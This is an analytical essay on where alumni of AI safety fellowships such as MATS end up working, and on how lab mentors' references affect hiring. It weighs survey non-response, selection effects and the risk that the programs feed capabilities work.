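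The larger problem is the people who didn't answer. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 are unknown. Among the 72 who replied, 56 worked on alignment. If none of the other 85 did, the true share was 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%. For anything in between:

true share = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × *q*

*q* is the share of non-respondents who work on alignment. Neither extreme is believable. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment (*q* = 39%), the true share would be 57%. It stays above half as long as *q* is at least 26%. The survey is therefore decent evidence that most early alumni stayed in the field, but poor evidence that 78% did. People who have left a field probably have less reason to answer its surveys, which would make 78% too high.

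MATS's more recent claims are single percentages without a published method. In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and MATS (2026) repeated this in June. Between these two statements, MATS gave the figure as "about 80%" of alumni in general in its call for summer 2026, without the cut-off date. For winter 2027, MATS gives 75% of pre-2026 alumni.

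The drop from 80% to 75% could reflect lower employment in the field among recent graduates rather than older alumni leaving. Of the 446 people who had gone through MATS by the end of 2025, 175 were in that year's two cohorts and about 271 were earlier graduates. If 80% of the earlier graduates still work in the field, an overall figure of 75% implies that about 67% of the 2025 graduates do. Recent graduates may still be looking for work or finishing a degree. MATS also changed the category from "AI safety/security" to "AI alignment, transparency, and security", so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

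MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, since the information is usually public. If the later percentages come from that search, they depend less on who answered a survey and more on how MATS classifies each job. MATS hasn't published its classification rules.

Clay's figure of about 80% gives the survey's figure only weak support. He found people through LinkedIn, so his set leaves out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship there. People who leave the field may drop the fellowship from their profile, which would push his figure up, much as non-response pushes up the survey's. His set has 218 people from MATS, just under half of MATS's own total, and includes some who were still in a fellowship. Clay extracted the data partly with AI tools and judged for himself who worked in AI safety. When a reader asked for his definition, he replied that he had been "eyeballing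 it a bit" and might return to the question more rigorously.

Some of Clay's 80% may also be in further training. He found that 11% of the people in his set later did another fellowship, though only 7% of those from MATS did.

LASR Labs reports the highest figure, saying that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security", which could include people who took such a job and later left it. It doesn't give the number of alumni. It used the same 90% in an earlier call, so either the rate held steady or nobody updated it. A typical cohort has 18 to 24 fellows, so two people would change a cohort's rate by about ten points.

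### Safety work at frontier labs

A reader of the 2024 survey asked MATS whether "alignment/control" included safety roles at labs, and what percentage of fellows had gone to labs in any role. MATS answered that people on lab safety teams had generally chosen that category, and that it would share a breakdown by employer separately. Two years later, the breakdown does not appear to be public.

MATS once gave a total for a list of employers, reporting in its winter 2026 call that "200+" alumni were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood, METR, Apollo "and more". MATS counted 80% of about 270 people, or roughly 217, as working in the field, so this list seems to cover nearly all of them. The total doesn't show how many were at the frontier labs, which could be 20 or 120.

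Clay's data put a loose upper limit on the share of fellows who do safety work at frontier labs. He found that most of the people working in AI safety were at nonprofits. If 80% of fellows are in the field and more than half of those are at nonprofits, fewer than 40% of all fellows do safety work elsewhere, and that group includes people in government, universities and start-ups as well as labs. The limit applies to nine fellowships together, several of them focused on policy or journalism, so MATS could be well above the average.

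Only one source compares fellows' plans with their results, and its findings are discouraging. In December 2024, MATS followed up with the 36 fellows of its spring 2024 extension, about five months after they finished, and 18 responded. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found "no clear successes" among those who had planned to. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs and three had no work. One person credited MATS for their being hired by a safety organization.

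This group is small, and five months is a short time to change jobs. The organizations these fellows wanted to join also had few openings. The labs have grown a lot since 2024, so the same follow-up might have different results now. Still, it shows that a cohort can want lab jobs and have access to well-connected mentors, yet mostly end up elsewhere in the short run.

Some fellows aim for jobs outside the labs. Kidd writes in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at a government AI safety institute, and that several already worked at UK AISI. One example is Joseph Bloom, who is on a MATS alumni page and heads UK AISI's work on model transparency.

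OpenAI is the only frontier lab among the employers LASR names. At least one former fellow joined its team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, although none of LASR's listed supervisors worked at OpenAI. If supervisors mainly drew fellows into their own companies, the list would be more likely to include Google DeepMind. However, one example is weak evidence, and LASR may have picked the names it thought applicants would like.

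A web report, *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, appears to supply the missing data, with results by cohort from a 2025 alumni survey and a column for frontier labs. It comes from the same unconfirmed website as the analysis of MATS's summer 2026 applicants. Its table and text are inconsistent on how many respondents work at safety organizations and on whether alumni credit MATS more for skills or for connections. The figures are not usable until MATS confirms the survey and explains the categories.

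### Other work at frontier labs

In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. MATS first published 7%, then corrected it because two of the five people it had counted finished the program too late to be in scope. Two of the remaining three had answered after the cut-off for the statistics. Including these two would give 3 out of 74 (4.1%), but MATS considers this misleading because it would include late replies only from people working on capabilities.

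The correction seems fair, but there are so few cases that a rule about dates is enough to change the result from 7% to 1.4%. People who had moved to capabilities work may also have been slower to answer a survey from a safety program, so the 85 who never answered may include more of them.

MATS quotes one of the three people as working on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another as being on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so these are central capabilities jobs, even if one is combined with safety work. The third person was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve safety. Capabilities work is therefore a different category from other work at a frontier lab, and the survey measured only capabilities work.

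Asked under his post how many fellows worked for the companies creating the risks, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. He didn't break this down by lab or role. Some of the 30 may work on policy, security or ordinary engineering, and others may do safety research on a team whose name doesn't show it.

If all 30 had come through MATS, they would be 14% of its 218 profiles. That is the upper limit for MATS within Clay's set, based on his estimate, and the true figure is probably lower because GovAI and other programs also send people to labs. In the extension follow-up, one of the 18 respondents had a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab. A shortage of safety jobs may push people toward such work. When MATS asked extension fellows about their plans, the options they listed included capabilities and general engineering roles.

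### Fellows who became lab mentors

Some former fellows have joined a lab and come back as mentors. One well-documented case is Bartosz Cywiński, who co-wrote the paper on models that keep secrets while at MATS. Two of his co-authors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, were then at Google DeepMind. He later joined the company and became a LASR supervisor.

Sara Price took a similar path to Anthropic. MATS quotes her as a fellow in its spring 2024 extension, which she called "the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more time to explore and collaborate. She now mentors in Anthropic's MATS stream. The follow-up of her cohort, which received 18 replies, found no clear success among people who wanted to join a lab. She may not have replied, or she may have joined Anthropic later. If she joined later, that would be a reason to follow fellows for longer than five months.

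Conmy may have led the two MATS projects in his biography as either a fellow or a mentor, so it is unconfirmed whether he was a fellow first.

Other careers show how easy these paths are to misread. Evan Hubinger mentored Marius Hobbhahn at MATS in early 2023. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, but Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and was then a nonprofit. He has since returned to MATS as a mentor. Nanda, who has mentored more MATS fellows than almost anyone, reached the labs through internships, as he recounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. He said one internship, at DeepMind, made AI safety feel like a career he could have. His first job was at Anthropic.

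The same essay has an example from outside the labs that helps with the question of cause. Adam Kaufman did MATS at Redwood Research and has worked there since. He said he would not have taken the job without an internship at Redwood, through MATS or otherwise. But he had met Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, at a student retreat before he applied to MATS, and thought that conversation had probably made the difference too. A list of mentors and later employers would include his MATS placement and his job but not the earlier conversation.

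### Mentoring or selection?

Testing whether a lab mentor raises a fellow's chance of a lab job would require comparing similar fellows with lab mentors and with other mentors. No published study appears to do this. Clay lists the routes from particular fellowships into particular labs as an open question for his data. He calls the effect of a fellowship on a person's career "the golden egg" and writes that several program leaders told him they wanted a measure of it.

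Because lab mentors choose their fellows, simply comparing their fellows' job rates with those of other fellows would be misleading. Suppose 40% of the strongest applicants and 5% of the others get lab jobs, regardless of who mentors them. If the strongest applicants make up 70% of the fellows with lab mentors and 20% of the fellows with other mentors, then 29.5% of those with lab mentors will get lab jobs, compared with 12% of the rest. This gap of 17.5 percentage points would be entirely due to selection.

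Fellows' preferences create the same problem. A fellow who wants to work at Anthropic has good reason to rank the Anthropic stream first, and would probably apply to Anthropic anyway. The research subject also matters, since labs hire more people for interpretability than for pandemic modelling.

MATS already has much of the data needed for a better comparison, including applicants' test scores and the rankings that applicants and streams gave each other. The most useful cases would be applicants who wanted a lab stream, ranked near the top for both that stream and a nonprofit one, and ended up in one or the other largely because of how many places each had. A researcher could then check where they worked two years later, counting jobs on lab safety teams separately from other lab jobs.

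Recording which lab hired each person would also help. If mentors help fellows get hired mainly through personal support, fellows should go disproportionately to their mentor's own company. A mentor who mainly improved a fellow's research would raise the chance of an offer from any lab. This test is harder to apply when mentors change employers, as Conmy did.

Sample size is a further obstacle. By the usual formula, a study would need about 200 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who get lab jobs. MATS had trained just over 500 people by June 2026, and only some had lab mentors. Far fewer could be closely matched, so the study would probably need several more cohorts or data from other programs.

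Even a good comparison of fellows with and without lab mentors could understate the effect of the labs' involvement, because both groups meet lab staff. MATS took its 2024 London extension cohort to Google DeepMind's offices, where fellows could pitch their projects to safety researchers. Kidd has also said that former MATS employees went on to manage Anthropic's external AI safety partnerships. Such contact could help everyone in a cohort and leave little difference between the two groups.

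The evidence on whether MATS helps alumni get jobs is mostly their own opinion. In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of this group, only 8% said MATS had not contributed to their progress. About half said it had improved their skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize. One respondent wrote that the skills and workshop paper from MATS "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment". These answers make it likely that the program helped some people, but they cover jobs in general rather than jobs at frontier labs, and they don't separate the mentor's contribution from the rest of the program.

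MATS reported that the mentors alumni rated most valuable had more experience and more time for their fellows, and included several safety researchers at labs. This is a point in favor of lab mentors, though a researcher at a nonprofit could also have that experience and time.

MATS has become more selective. In a discussion under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. A program this selective would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. Kidd has pointed out that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. He thinks MATS fellows should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

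Rejected applicants would make a good control group if someone tracked them, and those who only just missed a place would be the most informative. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis would be preferable to one by MATS, and in the later discussion he suggested that a long-term comparison of several programs might be worth doing. Such a study would measure the effect of MATS as a whole, but it would still need a breakdown by mentor to isolate the effect of the labs.

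Many influences on a person's career come before any mentor. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Some of these people worked at AI labs. A quarter named a university group, and six people (2%) named MATS. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and very small, so the 2% would surely be higher today. But many fellows have still largely decided what they want to work on before they arrive.

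### Do the programs feed capabilities work?

Critics worry that the programs recruit people to reduce the risks of AI, train them in machine learning, and then lose them to the companies that create those risks. One commenter on Kidd's essay argued that growth in the field was "just shoveling talent into" the frontier labs. The labs have the most money and the most sought-after jobs, so on this view a program that tries to place its fellows well will gradually send more of them to the labs, even if its organizers don't intend to.

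Kidd defended MATS against an early form of this criticism in 2023, in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. The alumni figures are a partial answer to it. In the 2024 survey, 56 people worked on alignment and one on capabilities, or three if both late replies count. The ratio of people in AI safety to people in other jobs at frontier labs is about 18 to one by Clay's percentages and 11 to one in the extension follow-up. If 18 to one is right, the program would do more harm than good overall only if each of those lab employees did more than 18 times as much harm as the average safety worker does good.

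For most jobs that seems unlikely. An engineer who makes pretraining much more efficient might be an exception, but few people have that much influence, and the lab could often have hired someone almost as good. Safety is also a much smaller field, so an extra researcher there probably makes more difference than one among the thousands who work on capabilities.

However, the ratio counts everyone on a lab safety team as a good outcome, which the commenter disputes. He argued that safety researchers at the labs had come under pressure to understate the danger, and that this had set the field back. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work was worth more than nothing and that he would like more people to do it. Better alumni records could establish how many people this argument is about, but they couldn't settle it, because the two sides disagree about the value of the work.

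The ratio also doesn't account for what people would have done otherwise. Someone who joins a lab's pretraining team after MATS adds to the harm the program causes if they would otherwise have stayed in academia, but not if they were already heading for that team. One survey respondent wrote that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure whether the change was for the better.

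Former fellows could also speed up capabilities without joining a lab. The commenter predicted that young founders from the safety community would end up building training environments to sell to the big labs. Kidd knew of two such companies, compared with about 150 organizations that he thought promoted safety. The commenter offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two. MATS counts founders of AI safety start-ups, about 10% of its pre-2025 alumni, among its successes. Its figures would show whether founders were doing this only if it also recorded what their companies sell and to whom.

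## Hiring managers' accounts: why a mentor's reference counts

Employers in AI safety say they learn more about a candidate from having worked with them than from credentials, interviews or even publications. A lab researcher who mentors a fellow gets that experience before the lab has to decide whether to hire them. This explains how a fellowship could lead to a job at a lab, but the employers' accounts don't count hires, so they don't show how often this happens.

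### The interviews

The main source is 23 interviews that MATS held in the last quarter of 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organizations based on its own knowledge of the field. They included labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. John Teichman alone conducted and analyzed the interviews and wrote the report.

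MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It doesn't say how many interviewees worked at frontier labs or how many held a particular view, so a statement about what "organizations" want could be based on three organizations or twenty. Governance employers made up a small part of the sample. MATS also has a stake in the answers, since evidence that fellowships are important for hiring helps it raise money. The interviewees, in turn, knew they were talking to a supplier of candidates. Findings that are unwelcome for MATS, such as the complaint that three months is often too short, are easier to believe.

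MATS ran an earlier round in winter and spring 2024. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had surveyed 31 lab leads and hiring managers, trying to reach the most senior safety person at every organization that was hiring. The published account, by yams, Jones and colleagues, describes 31 anonymous interviews with a group that also included funders, social scientists and policy experts, so it probably covers fewer than 31 employers.

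That account sorts researchers into Connectors, who create new research agendas; Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda; and Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Lab safety teams most wanted experienced Iterators, who could help clear a backlog of experiments. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed, writing that managers were the most important role the team was hiring for. A co-author replied that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators.

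The 2024 project began as a test of the common claim that a shortage of research leaders holds the field back. yams and colleagues found the claim only partly true, and mostly for mid-sized organizations. By late 2025, MATS was calling the lack of senior researchers a major bottleneck for technical organizations in general. The shortage may have worsened as the field grew, or the two rounds may have reached different people. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked.

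### From scarce supervisors to trusted references

A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the guidance drops, so a team can have money for new staff and still be unable to take them on. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and one person there had 18 people reporting to them. A weekly half-hour meeting with each would take nine hours a week, not counting time spent reading drafts. Kidd said the main constraint becomes whether a candidate is "good enough to warrant the extra management overhead."

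A hiring mistake therefore uses up supervision time as well as salary. Suppose a research lead has ten hours a week for supervision, an independent researcher needs one hour, and a struggling researcher needs four. Each struggling hire then takes up time that could have gone to supervising four independent researchers. The organizations MATS interviewed respond by hiring very selectively and looking for people who can contribute with little supervision from the start.

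AI tools may be making this worse for juniors. Interviewees said that experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

Independence and judgement are hard to see in an interview. A paper shows that a project succeeded, but if it has six authors, it may not show who had the idea that rescued it. A mentor knows because they were in the meetings. A lab mentor at MATS observes a fellow's work for about three months, or for nine or more if the fellow has an extension.

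A reference is useful only if the person giving it doesn't praise everyone. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Suppose one candidate in five can work independently. If a professor praises 95% of those candidates and 90% of the rest, a praised candidate has a 21% chance of being independent, barely above the original 20%. If a mentor endorses 80% of the independent candidates and 20% of the rest, an endorsed candidate has a 50% chance. Employers who know the mentor can judge how selective the mentor's praise is.

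It's not obvious that MATS mentors are the second kind. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors how strongly they believed each fellow should get further support, and the average answer was 8.1 out of 10. Their answers varied more when the question was more specific. They thought 23 of 56 fellows could get a job offer from a lab safety team within a year, and 9 could found a research organization.

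Even the specific answers may have been optimistic, since MATS found no clear case of someone joining a frontier lab as planned among the extension fellows who answered its follow-up. However, the mentors were judging what fellows could achieve, not how many jobs the labs would have open.

Interviewees in 2025 suggested that mentors give each departing fellow a structured evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make references easier to compare. It is unclear whether MATS has introduced such evaluations.

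### Three routes to an offer

The simplest route is for the mentor to hire the fellow. Some MATS mentors have done this, though apparently less often after the winter 2023–24 program than after the previous one. MATS suggested that fewer such hires might explain why fellows worried more about funding that winter.

The best-documented case at a lab is Arthur Conmy, whom Neel Nanda has named as a former fellow and who later became a mentor. Nanda said in 2025 that Conmy worked for him at Google DeepMind, leading its applied interpretability team. Josh Engels, another of Nanda's former fellows, posts research updates from Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and has co-written MATS work with Nanda. But Nanda also said that both men already had several excellent interpretability papers when they came to him. They might well have reached a lab without the fellowship.

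In a less certain case, the mentoring began before either person worked at a lab. According to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, Treutlein was a fellow under Evan Hubinger in summer 2022, when Hubinger was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Treutlein then started a PhD and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Hubinger had moved to Anthropic by then, but it is not known whether he played any part in the hiring. If he did, the mentoring took about two years to lead to a job, and a survey a few months after the program would have missed it.

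A mentor can also recommend a fellow to colleagues who are hiring. Interviewees valued strong endorsements from trusted colleagues almost as if they had worked with the candidate themselves. Recommendations may matter most in the Anthropic stream, where mentors often share projects and several people at the company can get to know the same fellow. There seems to be no public account of a lab mentor's recommendation leading to a particular offer. Bartosz Cywiński joined Google DeepMind after writing a paper with two of its researchers, which is consistent with a recommendation, but neither he nor they appear to have explained how he got the job. Employers usually keep references private, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that such offers are rare.

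A mentor's name can also help a fellow with employers other than the mentor's own. MATS tells applicants that people in the Anthropic stream often end up at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI, and of these only Anthropic employs the stream's mentors. Kidd said that a fellow leaves MATS with a reference from a senior researcher, proof of having passed a demanding selection, and a paper. The closest thing to a documented case is a fellow from the 2024 extension, who told MATS that being hired by a safety organization "probably only happened because of MATS" but didn't mention a mentor's reference.

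Having a mentor doesn't always remove the obstacles to a career in the field. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, one fellow still listed "Letters of recommendation/connections with senior researchers" among them, and another mentioned getting past the résumé screen at research labs.

MATS also introduces fellows to lab staff other than their mentors. The 2024 extension cohort, for example, visited Google DeepMind's London office. If the interviewees are right about what persuades employers, such visits probably lead to few offers on their own, because a researcher learns much less about a fellow from a short project pitch than from months of working together.

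Programs also get information about hiring from labs. In early 2026, MATS advertised for a program talent manager who would talk to mentors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations about their talent needs, as well as design applications and prepare shortlists. A lab's needs could therefore affect who gets the chance to earn a reference. This would help applicants who fit those needs, but it could work against someone better suited to an organization with few mentors. MATS has not made public how much weight it gives to these conversations.

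### Where a reference helps less

The MATS interviewees said that three-month projects often can't show whether a researcher is truly independent or does well only under close supervision. This is partly because mentors usually propose or shape the project, meet the fellow every week and warn them about dead ends. If a fellow never has to choose a direction alone, the mentor has little evidence that the fellow can do so.

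The extension should be a better test of independence because fellows get more autonomy, but mentors are usually less involved by then. They may have to judge a fellow's independence from occasional meetings and the finished paper, which is the kind of evidence mentoring was supposed to improve on.

Some employers instead proposed four-week work trials whose only purpose would be to assess candidates. They thought these trials could screen four to five times as many people. The shorter length would account for only a threefold increase over a 12-week program, so the rest would have to come from taking more people at once or running trials back to back. Fellows would also be less likely to finish a paper, which they would need if the employer turned them down.

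References seem to help least with production roles, where staff take ideas that safety researchers have tested and build them into commercial models. These staff have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Interviewees said people can't learn this work outside a frontier lab and usually need years of software engineering experience, so labs mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

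A fellow without internal access can't solve this by working harder on an outside project. Interviewees suggested that programs offer shared computing clusters and large codebases where fellows could practise working with other engineers, but those fellows would still be competing with people who know the lab's own systems. External candidates have a better chance at safety research jobs, especially with specific expertise, such as testing language models. Labs also set a high bar for programming in research roles, according to yams and colleagues, so a reference that praises only someone's ideas may not be enough.

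Some larger organizations told MATS that they had enough senior staff to take on more people but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount.

### When the supervisor may become the employer

The arrangement that makes a mentor's reference valuable also gives the mentor a lot of power. A lab mentor may choose the fellow, direct the project, decide whether to endorse an extension and later influence a job offer. Each decision may be reasonable, but a fellow who disagrees with the mentor in week 3 has to consider how that might affect the later decisions.

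MATS recognized part of this problem in its report on winter 2023–24. It wrote that fellows "can feel disincentivized from revealing problems" because mentors evaluate them for progression in the program, and possibly for outside funders. Hiding problems hurts the fellow and makes the reference less accurate. A mentor who never hears that a fellow was stuck may praise the fellow for working independently when a teammate had helped.

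Mentors have mixed incentives as well. A mentor who wants to finish a paper may encourage a fellow to extend when a job elsewhere would be better for the fellow. One who hopes to hire the fellow has little reason to recommend them enthusiastically to a competitor. A fellow may also avoid projects that could embarrass the mentor's company, even if the mentor would have welcomed those projects. These are inferences from the arrangement, and fellows don't seem to have publicly complained of any of them.

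MATS has several safeguards. The figures in the table are from its winter 2023–24 program.

| Safeguard | How it could help | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Research managers | Fellows can raise problems with someone other than the mentor | 92% of surveyed fellows met one at least once; average rating 7.9 out of 10 |
| Community manager | Handles conflicts, including those with mentors | Median gain in well-being of 5%, by fellows' own estimates; no count of conflicts |
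| Graded plans and outside funders | Extensions don't depend only on the mentor | 36 of 50 applicants accepted; no count of cases where the mentor was overruled |
| Central selection | Tests narrow the field before mentors choose | No published comparison of favoritism with and without it |

The clearest evidence is about research managers. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on fellows' feedback. Another said the manager's weekly meetings revealed small problems and dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later, if at all.

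But the mentor can also learn things through the same channel that the fellow would rather keep private. One mentor liked getting updates from someone else in case there was anything the fellow "doesn't say directly to me, but that I should know." MATS had said it would summarize fellows' situations for mentors with the fellows' consent. A fellow who wants to complain in confidence would still do better to see the community manager, since MATS tries to keep that role separate from evaluation where appropriate.

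Extensions may now have a weaker outside check. In 2024, alumni graded the fellows' research plans, and most fellows had to get funding from a grantmaker. MATS valued the grantmaker's decision as an external evaluation of the research. MATS now arranges the extension money itself, which spares fellows a stressful application but probably makes the mentor's endorsement more important. It may have replaced the grantmakers' judgement with some other review.

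Central selection does less to address the conflict because it happens before mentoring starts, and mentors still rank the final candidates. It can limit favoritism during selection. One mentor who was friends with an applicant used a scoring spreadsheet after MATS asked for a rigorous process, and later called it "kind of a pain" that took a lot of time without much benefit. This is one mentor's view of the effort involved, and it doesn't show whether the scores changed the decision.

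A simple improvement would be to have a second researcher, from another organization, evaluate each fellow who wants a reference or an extension. MATS has mentors from both labs and nonprofits, which could make this fairly easy. But it would take more of senior researchers' time, which the field is short of.

### Efficient hiring, or a drain on independent organizations?

The case for hiring through mentoring is that both sides learn a lot before committing. The lab avoids a bad hire, and the fellow finds out what working with the mentor is like. Mentoring can also help people with unusual backgrounds, because a mentor who has seen their work doesn't need to judge them by their university or previous employer. These benefits go mainly to people who get into a program. Kidd said that without references from trusted people it is "just very hard to get ahead," so applicants who are narrowly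 rejected can fall further behind.

Independent organizations can use the same method. Adam Kaufman went from MATS at Redwood to a job there. But these organizations are at a disadvantage when competing with the labs on pay. Kidd guessed on The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab might earn about $350,000. He estimated that research scientists at the nonprofit FAR.AI earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought that might have risen. A few nonprofits, such as METR, pay much more, but they can't offer equity.

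The labs also benefit from a trial that philanthropists largely pay for. A lab provides its mentor's time, and donors cover the fellow's stipend, housing and computing. If the fellow then joins the lab, those donors have in effect subsidized the lab's recruitment. They may not mind if they think safety work at a lab is as valuable as safety work elsewhere.

In a reply to comments on its winter 2023–24 report, MATS sympathized with the concern that young researchers might change their values after joining a lab, or find it hard to warn others about problems. It planned a workshop on safety culture in labs for that summer. Independent organizations can publish criticism of the labs without an employer's approval, so losing good researchers to the labs could weaken outside scrutiny as well as slow particular projects.

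How much independent organizations lose when labs hire fellows depends on whom they could have hired themselves. If they lack people to supervise juniors, they could not have taken many of the fellows who go to labs. But the fellows labs most want presumably need little supervision, so a small nonprofit could employ them too. The loss therefore probably consists mainly of a few very strong fellows. Most alumni who work in AI safety seem to be at nonprofits, but that doesn't show how many of the strongest go to labs.

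Losing a mentor could hurt an independent organization more than losing a fellow. According to an estimate in the 2024 discussion, one manager makes room for 5 to 10 other researchers. When someone like Fabien Roger moves from Redwood to Anthropic, the nonprofit may lose an experienced researcher and some of its ability to train and hire new ones. Anthropic gains that ability, and Roger now mentors in its MATS stream.
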